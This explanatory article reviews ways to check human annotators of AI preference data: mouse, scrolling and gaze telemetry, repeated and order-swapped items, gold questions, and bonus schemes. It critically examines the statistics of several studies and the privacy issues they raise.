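Researchers use mouse, scrolling and gaze records to check that annotators did the work and to predict which answer a person prefers. They make these predictions mainly for ordinary chatbot users, who rarely state their preferences. A record that helps predict preferences isn't necessarily a good check on annotators' work. Suppose a program correctly guesses 64% of careful annotators' choices from their mouse movements. A developer who rejected every label the program failed to guess would discard 36% of these annotators' work.

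### From raw events to features

A web page can log every click, key press, scroll and mouse movement, as well as when the annotator switches to another tab. Software then condenses the log into features.

| Feature | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll depth | The lowest part of the answer that appeared on screen, as a share of its height | A quick flick to the bottom gives 100% |
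| Share of text viewed | The share of the text that stayed on screen, or that the gaze reached | Text can be on screen without anyone reading it |
| Time on each answer | Total time with the mouse or gaze inside that answer's box | The mouse may rest on one answer while the person reads the other |
| Returns | How often the mouse or gaze goes back to an answer after visiting the other one | Both careful checking and indecision produce returns |
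| Changes of choice | How often the annotator picks a different answer before submitting | A change may be a corrected misclick |

Suppose an answer is 2,000 pixels tall and its box shows 500 pixels at a time. An annotator who scrolls down by 1,000 pixels has had the top 1,500 on screen, so the scroll depth is 75%. But if they spent 30 seconds at the top and one second scrolling, they can't have read much beyond the first quarter. A stricter measure would count each part of the text only if it stayed on screen long enough to read.

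An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes move in jumps and take in text during the pauses between them, called fixations. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within one degree for at least a tenth of a second. If someone looks at answer A, then B, then A, then B, the record shows three switches and one return to each answer.

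Even attentive readers don't fixate on every word. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) tracked the gaze of 24 people reading chatbot answers in a laboratory and found that they skipped about half the words on average. A developer who required a fixation on nearly every word would therefore reject almost everyone.

### Checking crowd workers

*Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) proposed judging crowd workers by how they work as well as by what they submit. In one example, two workers each have to tag an image. The lazy one types two tags in a row and submits them. The diligent one writes a tag, scrolls back to look at the image, pauses and then writes the next.

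The researchers logged this kind of behaviour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in three tasks: picking out nouns, tagging images and answering questions about a passage. They found that models could predict performance from behaviour alone, and that the models also worked on related tasks. The logs also measured task times more accurately than the marketplace did. In the noun task, which took 73 seconds on average, the marketplace's figure was off by an average of 21 seconds, partly because workers accepted jobs and left them open.

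Their models graded workers as pass or fail, which is easier than finding the wrong labels of a worker who is usually right. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues tried the harder task in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018). They logged the behavior of 106 workers who labeled web pages as relevant or not to a search, and compared each label with an expert's. About 66% of the labels were right, so a program that called every label right would be correct about 66% of the time. A model using totals such as clicks, scrolling and time was correct 68% of the time on workers it had not seen before, which is about 23 more labels classified correctly per 1,000.

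Goyal and colleagues report 70.3% for their approach, compared with 69.6% for a method that used each worker's past record but no behavioural data. A decision tree, the type of model Rzeszotarski and Kittur used, did worse than assuming every label was correct. Behaviour seems most useful for new workers, who have no record yet. Goyal and colleagues also used the predictions to decide when a page needed another label, which cut labelling costs by 9% without lowering quality.

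Telemetry worked much better for drawing outlines around objects in images. Heim, Seitel and colleagues (2016), in *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence*, collected 20,000 outlines of cats and cars. They trained a model to estimate each outline's quality from features such as mouse speed, zooming, corrections and how well the line followed edges in the image. They measured true quality by the overlap between the worker's area U and a reference area V:

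$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2|U \cap V|}{|U| + |V|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the areas don't overlap. Estimates of this score were typically off by 0.05 for cats and 0.12 for cars. The error roughly doubled when the researchers removed the clickstream features and kept only those based on the image and the finished outline. By discarding poor outlines and giving more weight to good ones, they needed about 75% fewer outlines than a majority vote to reach the same quality. That saving assumes the developer doesn't pay for the rejected outlines.

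An outline is a record of mouse movement, so mouse data can be expected to predict its quality. In a chatbot comparison, the annotator does most of the work mentally and then clicks once. About 2% of the outlines were poor but received high quality estimates from Heim and colleagues' model. For cars, these were mostly careful outlines of the wrong object, such as a truck. This kind of mistake matters for chatbot comparisons because an annotator who carefully applies the wrong criterion would also go undetected.

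### Forecasters who copied the consensus

Researchers can also use telemetry to group people by their habits without knowing the correct answers. In *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) studied 547 paid workers who estimated the chances of geopolitical events. The website showed them a chart of the average forecast, which a lazy worker could copy. The researchers broke each worker's log into sequences of actions and time gaps, then grouped workers with similar sequences.

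One group of 104 workers copied the average exactly in 3.6% of their forecasts, compared with 2.5% to 2.8% in the other groups. The difference was statistically significant but small, about one extra copied forecast per hundred. The group's forecasts were no less accurate. Its most distinctive habit was opening news articles and then forecasting between a minute and an hour later, which would normally look diligent. The evidence seems weak for calling the group low-quality, as Matsui and colleagues do. A developer who wants to catch copying would do better to compare each forecast directly with the chart.

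### Screening by how much people read

For chatbot answers, the most detailed mouse and gaze records come from IFLLM, a dataset that Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. It contains 1,336 tasks from 59 Mechanical Turk workers. In each task, a worker chose a topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks the worker compared two answers side by side, and in the other 641 they judged one answer at a time. About every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse position, the gaze position estimated from a webcam, and the text character at each position.

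Chang and colleagues began with 83 workers and used the gaze records to look for people who weren't reading. For each worker, they calculated the share of gaze records that fell inside the answer boxes and how far through the text the gaze got on average. They set the cut-off at 0.75 for the first measure and 0.3 for the second. On a 1,000-character answer, for example, someone whose gaze never got past character 250 would score 0.25 on the second measure.

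This flagged 39 workers, nearly half of the total. The researchers then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 workers whose summaries were weak or noncommittal. These 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks.

This is the IFLLM result most relevant to checking workers' work, but it doesn't really test the filter. The researchers kept 15 of the flagged workers, so the gaze cut-offs alone would have removed many people whose summaries were acceptable. They also don't report whether the removed workers' preferences were less consistent or less accurate than the others'. The filter was a reasonable way to decide whose work to read more closely.

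### Predicting preferences from the mouse and gaze

Chang and colleagues mainly aimed to predict preferences. They point out that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, whereas almost everyone who uses a computer moves a mouse.

They trained several models to predict which of two answers a worker had preferred. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, perhaps because the answers came from good chatbots and seldom had obvious faults. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% with mouse and gaze features, including the furthest character reached and the time spent on each answer. The researchers explain that people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and to finish reading it.

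| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only (ModernBERT, a small language model) | 55.5% |
| Text, mouse and gaze features (ModernBERT) | 59.0% |
| All features (random forest) | 60.7% |
| Best 50 features (random forest) | 64.2% |
| Best 50 features, without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Best 50 features, without gaze | 62.7% |

The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best 50 features using all the comparisons, including those on which they later tested the model. The 60.7% for the random forest with all features avoids this problem. It is still better than the text-only result, but by 5 points instead of 9.

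The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model scored answers from before and after this training on a scale of 1 to 10. Predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate. The workers' own labels raised the score by 0.11, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers used a different training method for them. Unlike the labels, the predictions came with a degree of confidence that the training could use.

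### Why the mouse helps with long answers

In IFLLM, long answers overflowed their boxes, and workers had to move the mouse over a box to scroll it. The mouse therefore showed which answer a worker was reading and roughly how far they had got. Short answers needed no scrolling, so the mouse could stay anywhere. Mouse and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers but only weakly for short ones, and the random forest relied much more on gaze when answers were short.

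The link between mouse and gaze may be weaker in ordinary use, because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. If both answers scroll together as one page, scrolling can't show which one the annotator is reading, so a developer who wants useful mouse records should give each answer its own scrolling box.

### Gaze and confidence in image comparisons

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether gaze could reveal a person's confidence as well as their choice. Thirty people each made 60 comparisons. In each one, they saw a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side, pressed an arrow key to choose one and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second.

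People divided their attention about evenly until roughly the last second, then turned towards the image they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but this isn't very useful because the person gives the actual answer a moment later. Without the last fixation, a model using the other gaze features was right 68% of the time, because people looked slightly longer at the image they chose (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often. The researchers think it may be premature to replace labels with gaze.

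They had a more practical result for confidence. They combined the low and medium ratings into one "uncertain" group, which made up 55% of the trials. The number of times a person's gaze switched between the images separated confident from uncertain choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time. The advantage looks smaller when measured by area under the curve, which was 0.70 for switches and 0.66 for response time. Uncertain people took longer and also switched more often, at 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 when it was high. That is a difference of less than one switch in a typical 11-second trial.

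Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using gaze switches to give uncertain labels less weight or to send them for a second review. But the study tested only whether gaze matched people's own confidence ratings, which a developer can ask for directly. Gaze would be more valuable if it could identify people who misjudge or misreport their confidence. Testing that would require comparing gaze with a different measure, such as whether people make the same choice again later.

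Returns may also mean something different for text. De Langis and colleagues linked re-reading to higher agreement, possibly because people who go back to check a sentence are more careful than those who read straight through.

### Slow reading and simulated gaze

Spending more time on an answer doesn't always mean that people like it. In OASST-ETC, people spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers, whereas in IFLLM they tended to spend more time in total on the answer they preferred. Both can be true, since the preferred answers in OASST-ETC had more words, and a confusing sentence takes longer to read. OASST-ETC also took "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset's labels, not from the choices of the people whose eyes it tracked. Its result is therefore more informative about how people read good and bad answers than about how to predict an individual's choice.

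In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used programs to estimate gaze from the text alone, including how long readers would look at each word. Adding these estimates to a reward model's input raised its accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.5% to 71.5% in one test. Such estimates can help predict preferences, but they can't help check an annotator's work, because they are the same for every annotator, including one who never looked at the text.

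### Calibration and device differences

An eye tracker needs calibration, in which the person looks at known points so that the software can match their eye positions to places on the screen. Papadopoulos and colleagues' laboratory tracker had an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. A tracker with that error can show which of two images someone is looking at, but it can place their gaze on the wrong line of text.

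Calibration can also drift during a session. OASST-ETC had participants look at a cross before each answer to measure and correct the error. It also corrected fixations that had apparently slipped to the line above or below, but still had to replace two participants because of poor recordings.

Webcams track gaze less precisely. IFLLM workers had to click eight buttons around the screen while looking at them, then pass an accuracy test with a threshold of 70%. The website also used large text and wide line spacing to reduce the effect of gaze errors. But if a worker later leans back or the light changes, the estimated gaze may fall outside the answer boxes, and a filter based on gaze could flag an attentive worker as inattentive. Repeating a short calibration between items would let the developer discard bad gaze data without discarding the labels.

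Mouse and scrolling records also depend on the annotator's device and browser. Rzeszotarski and Kittur excluded 15 of 200 submissions in their noun task because the browsers sent no logs, and some browsers didn't report when a worker switched to another window. An annotator with a large monitor may see a whole answer without scrolling, and one with a touchscreen has no mouse pointer to track. A rule that requires scrolling or mouse movement could flag these annotators because of their equipment. The developer should record the size of the screen and of each answer box, and treat a missing log as missing information instead of evidence of cheating.

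### Consent and privacy

A script can collect these records without the annotator noticing. Rzeszotarski and Kittur warned about this in 2011 and had workers press a button to upload their logs. Chang and colleagues asked for consent to use the webcam, kept no video and replaced workers' identifiers before releasing the data. They worry that their results will encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without permission. Papadopoulos and colleagues also warn that someone could secretly infer people's preferences from their gaze in order to manipulate them.

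Removing names may not make mouse records anonymous. Heim and colleagues cite security systems that identify people by how they move the mouse, and suggest using similar methods to catch banned workers who return under new accounts. The same technique could link an honest annotator's work across projects that were meant to be separate. Raw key presses are even more sensitive because they can include text the annotator typed and then deleted.

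Consent is also less free when a person's pay depends on it. An annotator who objects to a webcam should be able to do the task without one, and the developer shouldn't take the refusal as a sign of poor work.

For many checks, the developer doesn't need the raw records. The annotator's browser could calculate how much of each answer appeared on screen and for how long, then send only those numbers. This would reveal much less about the annotator but still catch someone who never opened the second half of an answer. However, a summary is easier to fake than a full log. Rzeszotarski and Kittur merged long runs of scrolling into single events so that pointless scrolling would not be mistaken for work, but software that imitates human behaviour can produce a convincing mixture of events.

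## Repeated items and questions with known answers

A developer who doesn't trust the interface logs can test the labels directly by mixing repeated items and gold questions (questions with known answers) in with the ordinary items. Annotators can't pass either check by faking activity such as scrolling. An annotator's self-consistency is the share of repeated items on which they give the same answer.

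A plain repeat shows the item exactly as before, so an annotator who always clicks the left answer agrees with themselves every time. If the developer swaps the positions of the two answers on the repeat, this annotator contradicts themselves every time. Someone who clicks left 80% of the time without reading picks the same answer on 68% of plain repeats and 32% of swapped ones. When the developer swaps half of the repeats, anyone who ignores the content agrees with themselves 50% of the time on average, whichever side they favour.

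The developer can also reword the item without changing its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking "How dangerous is this prompt?" instead of asking how harmful it is. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would not be a fair test, because it adds a criterion.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | Random clicking, or no settled preference | A habit of clicking left |
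| Order-swapped repeat | A habit of choosing one side | A habit of choosing the longer answer |
| Reworded repeat | Reactions to particular words | A rule that ignores the wording |
| Gold question | Carelessness or lack of competence | Carelessness limited to harder items |
| Instructed attention check (an item that tells the annotator which answer to pick) | Failure to read the instruction | Skimming for instructions and guessing the rest |

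### Why repeats can reveal more than an expert

Suppose an annotator pays attention to each item with probability h and otherwise picks an answer at random. Even when they pay attention both times, they change their answer with probability c. The two labels then match with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = h^2(1-c) + (1-h^2)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 h^2(1-2c)$$

With h = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the annotator is attentive both times on 64% of repeats, and the two labels match on 90% of those. On the other 36%, at least one label is a guess, so the labels match half the time. Overall, the labels match on 57.6% + 18% = 75.6% of repeats, compared with 50% for an annotator who always guesses.

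The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same items and see how often the annotator agrees. If attentive annotators choose A with probability p and the expert chooses it with probability p_e, the two agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac12 + 2h\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$$

Suppose an item splits people 60 to 40, and an expert who is always attentive has the same 60% chance of preferring A as anyone else. The annotator with h = 0.8 would agree with this expert 51.6% of the time, compared with 52% for a perfectly attentive annotator and 50% for a guesser. If all the items were like this one, it would take about 16 repeats to put the annotator with h = 0.8 two standard errors above a guesser, but about 3,900 items with expert labels.

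Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this case for repeats in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Their formula for expert checks gives the same 51.6%, but their formula for repeats gives 82% instead of 75.6%. They assume that an annotator is either attentive to an item or not, whereas the calculation above lets attention vary from one showing to the next. Varying attention seems more realistic when the showings are days apart.

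They also prove limits on how precisely each method can measure attention. With n checks, the error in the estimate of h shrinks no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\bar c\sqrt n}\ \text{ for expert checks,}\qquad \frac{1}{(1-\delta)\sqrt n}\ \text{ for repeats}$$

up to a constant. Here c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½) over the items, and δ is twice the rate at which attentive annotators change their answers. By this measure, repeats are better whenever 1 − δ exceeds c̄. In the example, 1 − δ is 0.8 and c̄ is 0.04.

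Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this to four preference datasets, using estimates of how people would split on each item. On three of them, even an ideal checker who knew every split would need 100 to 500 items to judge one annotator with reasonable confidence. Far fewer would be enough for the fourth, Skywork, because most of its comparisons are clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly review would require an expert to redo a few hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

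### When people are torn

Repeated items can help explain why people split 60 to 40 between A and B. Six in ten may firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone may be torn and pick A 60% of the time. An expert check gives 51.6% in both cases, but people with firm preferences would repeat their answers much more consistently than people who are torn.

| Why the item splits people 60 to 40 | Repeats match (h = 0.8) | Agreement with expert |
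|---|---|---|
| People have different, fairly firm preferences (c = 0.1) | 75.6% | 51.6% |
| Everyone is torn (c = 0.48) | 51.3% | 51.6% |

When everyone is torn between two answers, repeating an item works no better than checking answers against an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attentive annotators change their answers at the same rate on every item, however close the comparison. They chose this rate instead of measuring it, and set it at just 1% in their main payment simulations.

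The 68% match rate in the three-day study mentioned earlier could reflect a much higher rate of change, but it could also reflect inattention. The match rate depends only on the product h²(1 − 2c), so 68% is consistent with people who were always attentive and changed their minds on 32% of the items, or with people who never changed their minds but were attentive only 60% of the time.

A developer can partly separate the effect of the items from the effect of the annotator by comparing annotators on the same repeated items. If most people repeat their earlier answer on 85% of them and one person does so on 55%, the items can't fully explain that person's low score. The score still doesn't show whether the person was careless or had unusually weak preferences.

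### Planning the repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at random, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For five annotators who each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per person.

The suggested minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough only to catch very bad work. With 20 repeats, a match rate of 75.6% has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. A perfectly attentive annotator with c = 0.1 would match 90% of the time, which is only 1.5 standard errors higher. With 100 repeats, the standard error falls to about 4 points, and the two match rates are easy to tell apart.

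Annotators' memory of their earlier answers inflates the match rate. If the annotator in the example recognizes 30% of the repeats and copies their earlier answers, the rate rises from 75.6% to about 83%. A longer gap between repeats makes recognition less likely, but it also gives annotators more time to change their minds for good reasons.

### Self-contradiction in PRISM and PluriHarms

Preference datasets seldom contain deliberate repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for accidental ones in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts that were similar in meaning and scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

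| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The researchers conclude that annotators routinely contradict themselves and that a few bad annotators are not to blame. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

The main problem is that pairs with similar prompts are not necessarily repeats, because the answers can differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the person gave different scores to different answers, as annotators are supposed to do. The paper also reports a second count for PRISM, using the same similarity threshold, in which 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, but doesn't explain why this is so far from 19.9%. The second rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether prompts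 had to be identical or only loosely related. If it measured unstable opinions about the same thing, it should have been lower for identical prompts, so it may mostly reflect how widely people's scores vary.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and its researchers judged that four of the pairs should get different scores. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the scores differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

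Their closer analysis of the seven pairs is more convincing. On the three pairs treated as equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Together these make up 78 of the 673 paired scores, or 11.6%, about a third of the headline rate. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference. The average scores for the two reactor prompts were 15 points apart, which suggests that many people found the first worse.

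### The 15-point threshold

A person can give the same answer two scores 15 points apart without changing their opinion. Suppose their view of the answer is stable, but their scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points because they place the slider roughly. Two scores will then be at least 15 points apart 29% of the time. Many such gaps, such as 80 versus 65, would also not change the result of a pairwise comparison with a clearly worse answer.

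Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores. They also tried thresholds of one and two standard deviations, calculated separately for each annotator. In a larger set of loosely similar PRISM pairs, the share counted as inconsistent was 54% with the fixed threshold, 46% with one personal standard deviation and 21% with two. Large contradictions exist whichever threshold is used, but estimates of how common they are depend on that choice.

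### The 44 cases classified by hand

The 44 cases mentioned earlier are the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, answer and chatbot. The two scores in each pair were 35 points apart on average.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
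| Measurement artifact: confusion or failure to read | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

These are true repeats, so they avoid the problem of items that are merely similar. But all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so classifying 25 of them as non-attitudes doesn't show that 57% of all PRISM scores are meaningless. The greeting alone can account for three of the 44 cases, since three scores make three pairs.

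The categories also depend heavily on how the researchers judged the content. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, because they couldn't imagine a preference that would explain the gap. They classified none of the subjective, value-laden or task-based cases that way. They present this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it largely results from their use of content type to assign the categories. For example, they would have classified someone who scored the Kanye answer without reading it as having a constructed preference.

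The developer's next step depends on the category. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking a better question where preferences are constructed, and fixing the interface or screening annotators where there are artifacts. A low self-consistency score can be a reason to look at the items, but it doesn't show which of these remedies they need.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

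The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, from harmful to harmless or the reverse. If this is true, a developer could change what counts as harmful just by screening annotators.

However, this analysis doesn't use repeats or even similar prompts. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme:

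$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected from a random set of their scores}}$$

Suppose three privacy prompts range from harmless to very dangerous. One annotator scores them 10, 50 and 90, and another gives all three 70. If both annotators' scores vary equally overall, the formula rates the more discerning annotator as less consistent, because that annotator's scores vary more across these three prompts.

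The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the other half. The abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half should raise the overall average by only about half as much, because that average already includes the more consistent half's scores.

The paper's appendix doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from the results of its simulation, which repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. A fair test would also remove a random half, because verdicts on closely contested prompts can flip no matter which annotators are removed.

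The results suggest that inconsistency is not a fixed trait of bad workers. The scores formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of careless people, and were barely related to age, education, politics or personality. Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between annotators. The results do not establish whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

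### A test with ten gold questions

Gold questions avoid much of this ambiguity because the developer has decided beforehand what a good label is. Suppose annotators must get at least 8 of 10 right. For someone who is right with probability q on each question, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}q^k(1-q)^{10-k}$$

An annotator who answers 95% of questions correctly passes the test 98.8% of the time, and a pure guesser passes 5.5% of the time. The test is much worse at detecting people who guess only some of the time. The table compares this test with a longer one that careful annotators pass equally often.

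| Annotator | Right on each question | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 95% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Guesses on a fifth of the items | 86% | 84.5% | 15.6% |
| Guesses on half of the items | 72.5% | 45.2% | under 0.1% |
| Guesses on everything | 50% | 5.5% | practically never |

Some careful people will fail even a lenient test if the developer repeats it often. An always-attentive annotator with a 98.8% chance of passing each weekly test has a 44% chance of failing at least once in 50 weeks. Adding up the results over several weeks is therefore better than dismissing someone after one failure.

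### Choosing gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), requires golden questions to have nearly certain answers and to look like the ordinary items.

Careful annotators can fail a test because of their taste if its questions don't have near-certain answers. If only 60% of careful annotators agree with the official answer to each question, a careful annotator has a 17% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 right. The developer can't tell whether someone who fails was guessing or just disagreed.

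Gold questions need to look like ordinary ones because annotators who recognize them can answer only those carefully and score well while guessing on everything else. A small set of gold questions has the same weakness, since annotators can learn or share the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

To find suitable questions, they propose running a reward model over the unlabelled items. The model estimates the probability p̂ that people will prefer A, and the developer picks the items with the highest certainty, 2|p̂ − ½|. Experts can then check the selection. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the items in the top tenth by certainty.

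This test was somewhat generous. For one dataset the researchers excluded ties, and for another they kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. A third, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 instead of people. A reward model can also give a high-confidence prediction for a bad reason, such as a bias toward long answers learned from earlier annotators, so the expert check is worth the cost.

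Gold questions need to have certain answers and to resemble ordinary items. These requirements conflict because the items with the most certain answers are much easier than the rest, even when the format is the same. If most comparisons are between two good chatbot answers, a comparison between a sensible answer and a dangerous one will stand out. Annotators may also be careful on easy items and give up on hard ones, which easy gold questions can't detect. A developer can reduce both problems by including plenty of easy ordinary items and by choosing some gold questions whose answers are certain only after careful reading, such as a long answer with one clear factual error.

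### Comparison with instructed attention checks

Surveys often use instructed checks instead, such as an item that tells people to select the first option. The correct answer is certain, but these checks are easy to spot. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person read nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks. Half the participants saw these as ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two questions with an added line saying which answer to select. Everyone knew that their bonus, worth half the base payment, depended on the checks.

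The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven items, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated good annotators from bad ones more clearly, as expected, but the evidence is weak. With seven items, one mistake changes a person's score by 14 points. If half of each group had passed, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is more than the observed difference of 4.

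Another reason gold questions predict accuracy better is that they require the same skill as the other seven items, judging which answer is safer, while an instructed check requires only reading one line. Someone who reads carefully but has a poor sense of what is dangerous will fail the gold questions and pass the instructed checks. This is an advantage for a developer who wants good labels, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate attention.

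The researchers suggest that gold questions also influence annotators' behavior more strongly. The gap can't show this, because it is between people who passed and people who failed. A better test would compare the two groups' average accuracy, counting all 45 people in each.

### Paying for passed checks

Checks can also motivate annotators if their pay depends on the results. The simplest scheme is a binary bonus, a fixed sum for reaching a cut-off. A linear bonus instead rises with each check passed. If an annotator passes k of n checks, the payments are

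$$\text{binary: } w + b\ \text{ if } k \ge k_0,\ \text{otherwise } w \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } w + b\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where w is the base payment, b is the bonus and k₀ is the cut-off.

A binary bonus gives annotators a strong incentive to improve near the cut-off and almost none elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 gold questions and a $10 bonus for getting at least 90 right. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items can expect $1.56, and one who stops guessing can expect $9.89. With a linear bonus that pays 10 cents per correct answer, the same change raises the expected payment only from $8.60 to $9.50. But an annotator who is already right 95% of the time would gain only 11 cents from becoming perfect under the binary bonus, compared with 50 cents under the linear one.

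Liu, Wang and colleagues study the two schemes with a principal-agent model, which economists use for situations where an employer can't directly see how hard someone works. The annotator chooses how often to pay attention, weighing pay against effort, and dislikes risk. The researchers compare the developer's profit with what it would be if attention were directly visible. As the number of checks n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

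$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ with a binary bonus,}\qquad \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ with a linear bonus}$$

Increasing the number of checks from 10 to 1,000 thus cuts the shortfall about 17-fold with a binary bonus and 100-fold with a linear one. They also prove that no payment scheme can shrink it faster than 1/(In).

This is because annotators respond to the cut-off. With many checks, annotators well above it are almost sure of the bonus, so they can save effort by letting their performance fall towards it. They stop a little above the cut-off, where they still have a probability of about 1/√(n log n) of losing the bonus through bad luck. They dislike this risk, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept it. With a linear bonus, bad luck on a few checks costs them only a few cents.

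The quantity I is the Fisher information from one check, meaning how much one result reveals about attention. If an annotator passes each check with probability (1 + ch)/2, where c now stands for how strongly attention affects the result,

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2h^2}$$

In the earlier example, c is 0.8 for repeats in the researchers' version of the model and 0.04 for expert checks on items that split people 60 to 40. With h = 0.8, I is 1.08 for repeats and 0.0016 for expert checks, so a linear bonus would need nearly 700 times as many expert checks as repeats to do equally well.

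The advantage of linear bonuses depends on the assumptions. If annotators don't mind risk, a suitable linear bonus eliminates the shortfall with any number of checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues contrast their result with one by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who found that when people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, binary bonuses do best and the shortfall shrinks exponentially. The formulas describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks, so they don't show which scheme is better with 20 checks.

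Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result for binary bonuses to other kinds of work, such as writing answers that receive a quality score. They note that binary bonuses have a practical advantage, because a cut-off gives the developer clearer control over the quality annotators aim for. Neither team compared the two schemes with real annotators. Everyone in the Prolific experiment was eligible for the same binary bonus.

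A more serious problem with the theory is its assumption that inattentive annotators can only guess at random. In practice, someone whose pay depends on self-consistency can take the easier option of following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. This takes almost no reading and produces perfect agreement on plain and order-swapped repeats. Paying for self-consistency alone could therefore encourage the mechanical labelling that the developer wants to prevent. Gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse would catch annotators who follow this rule, so a developer who pays for consistency needs some of them.

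### Consistent misreadings

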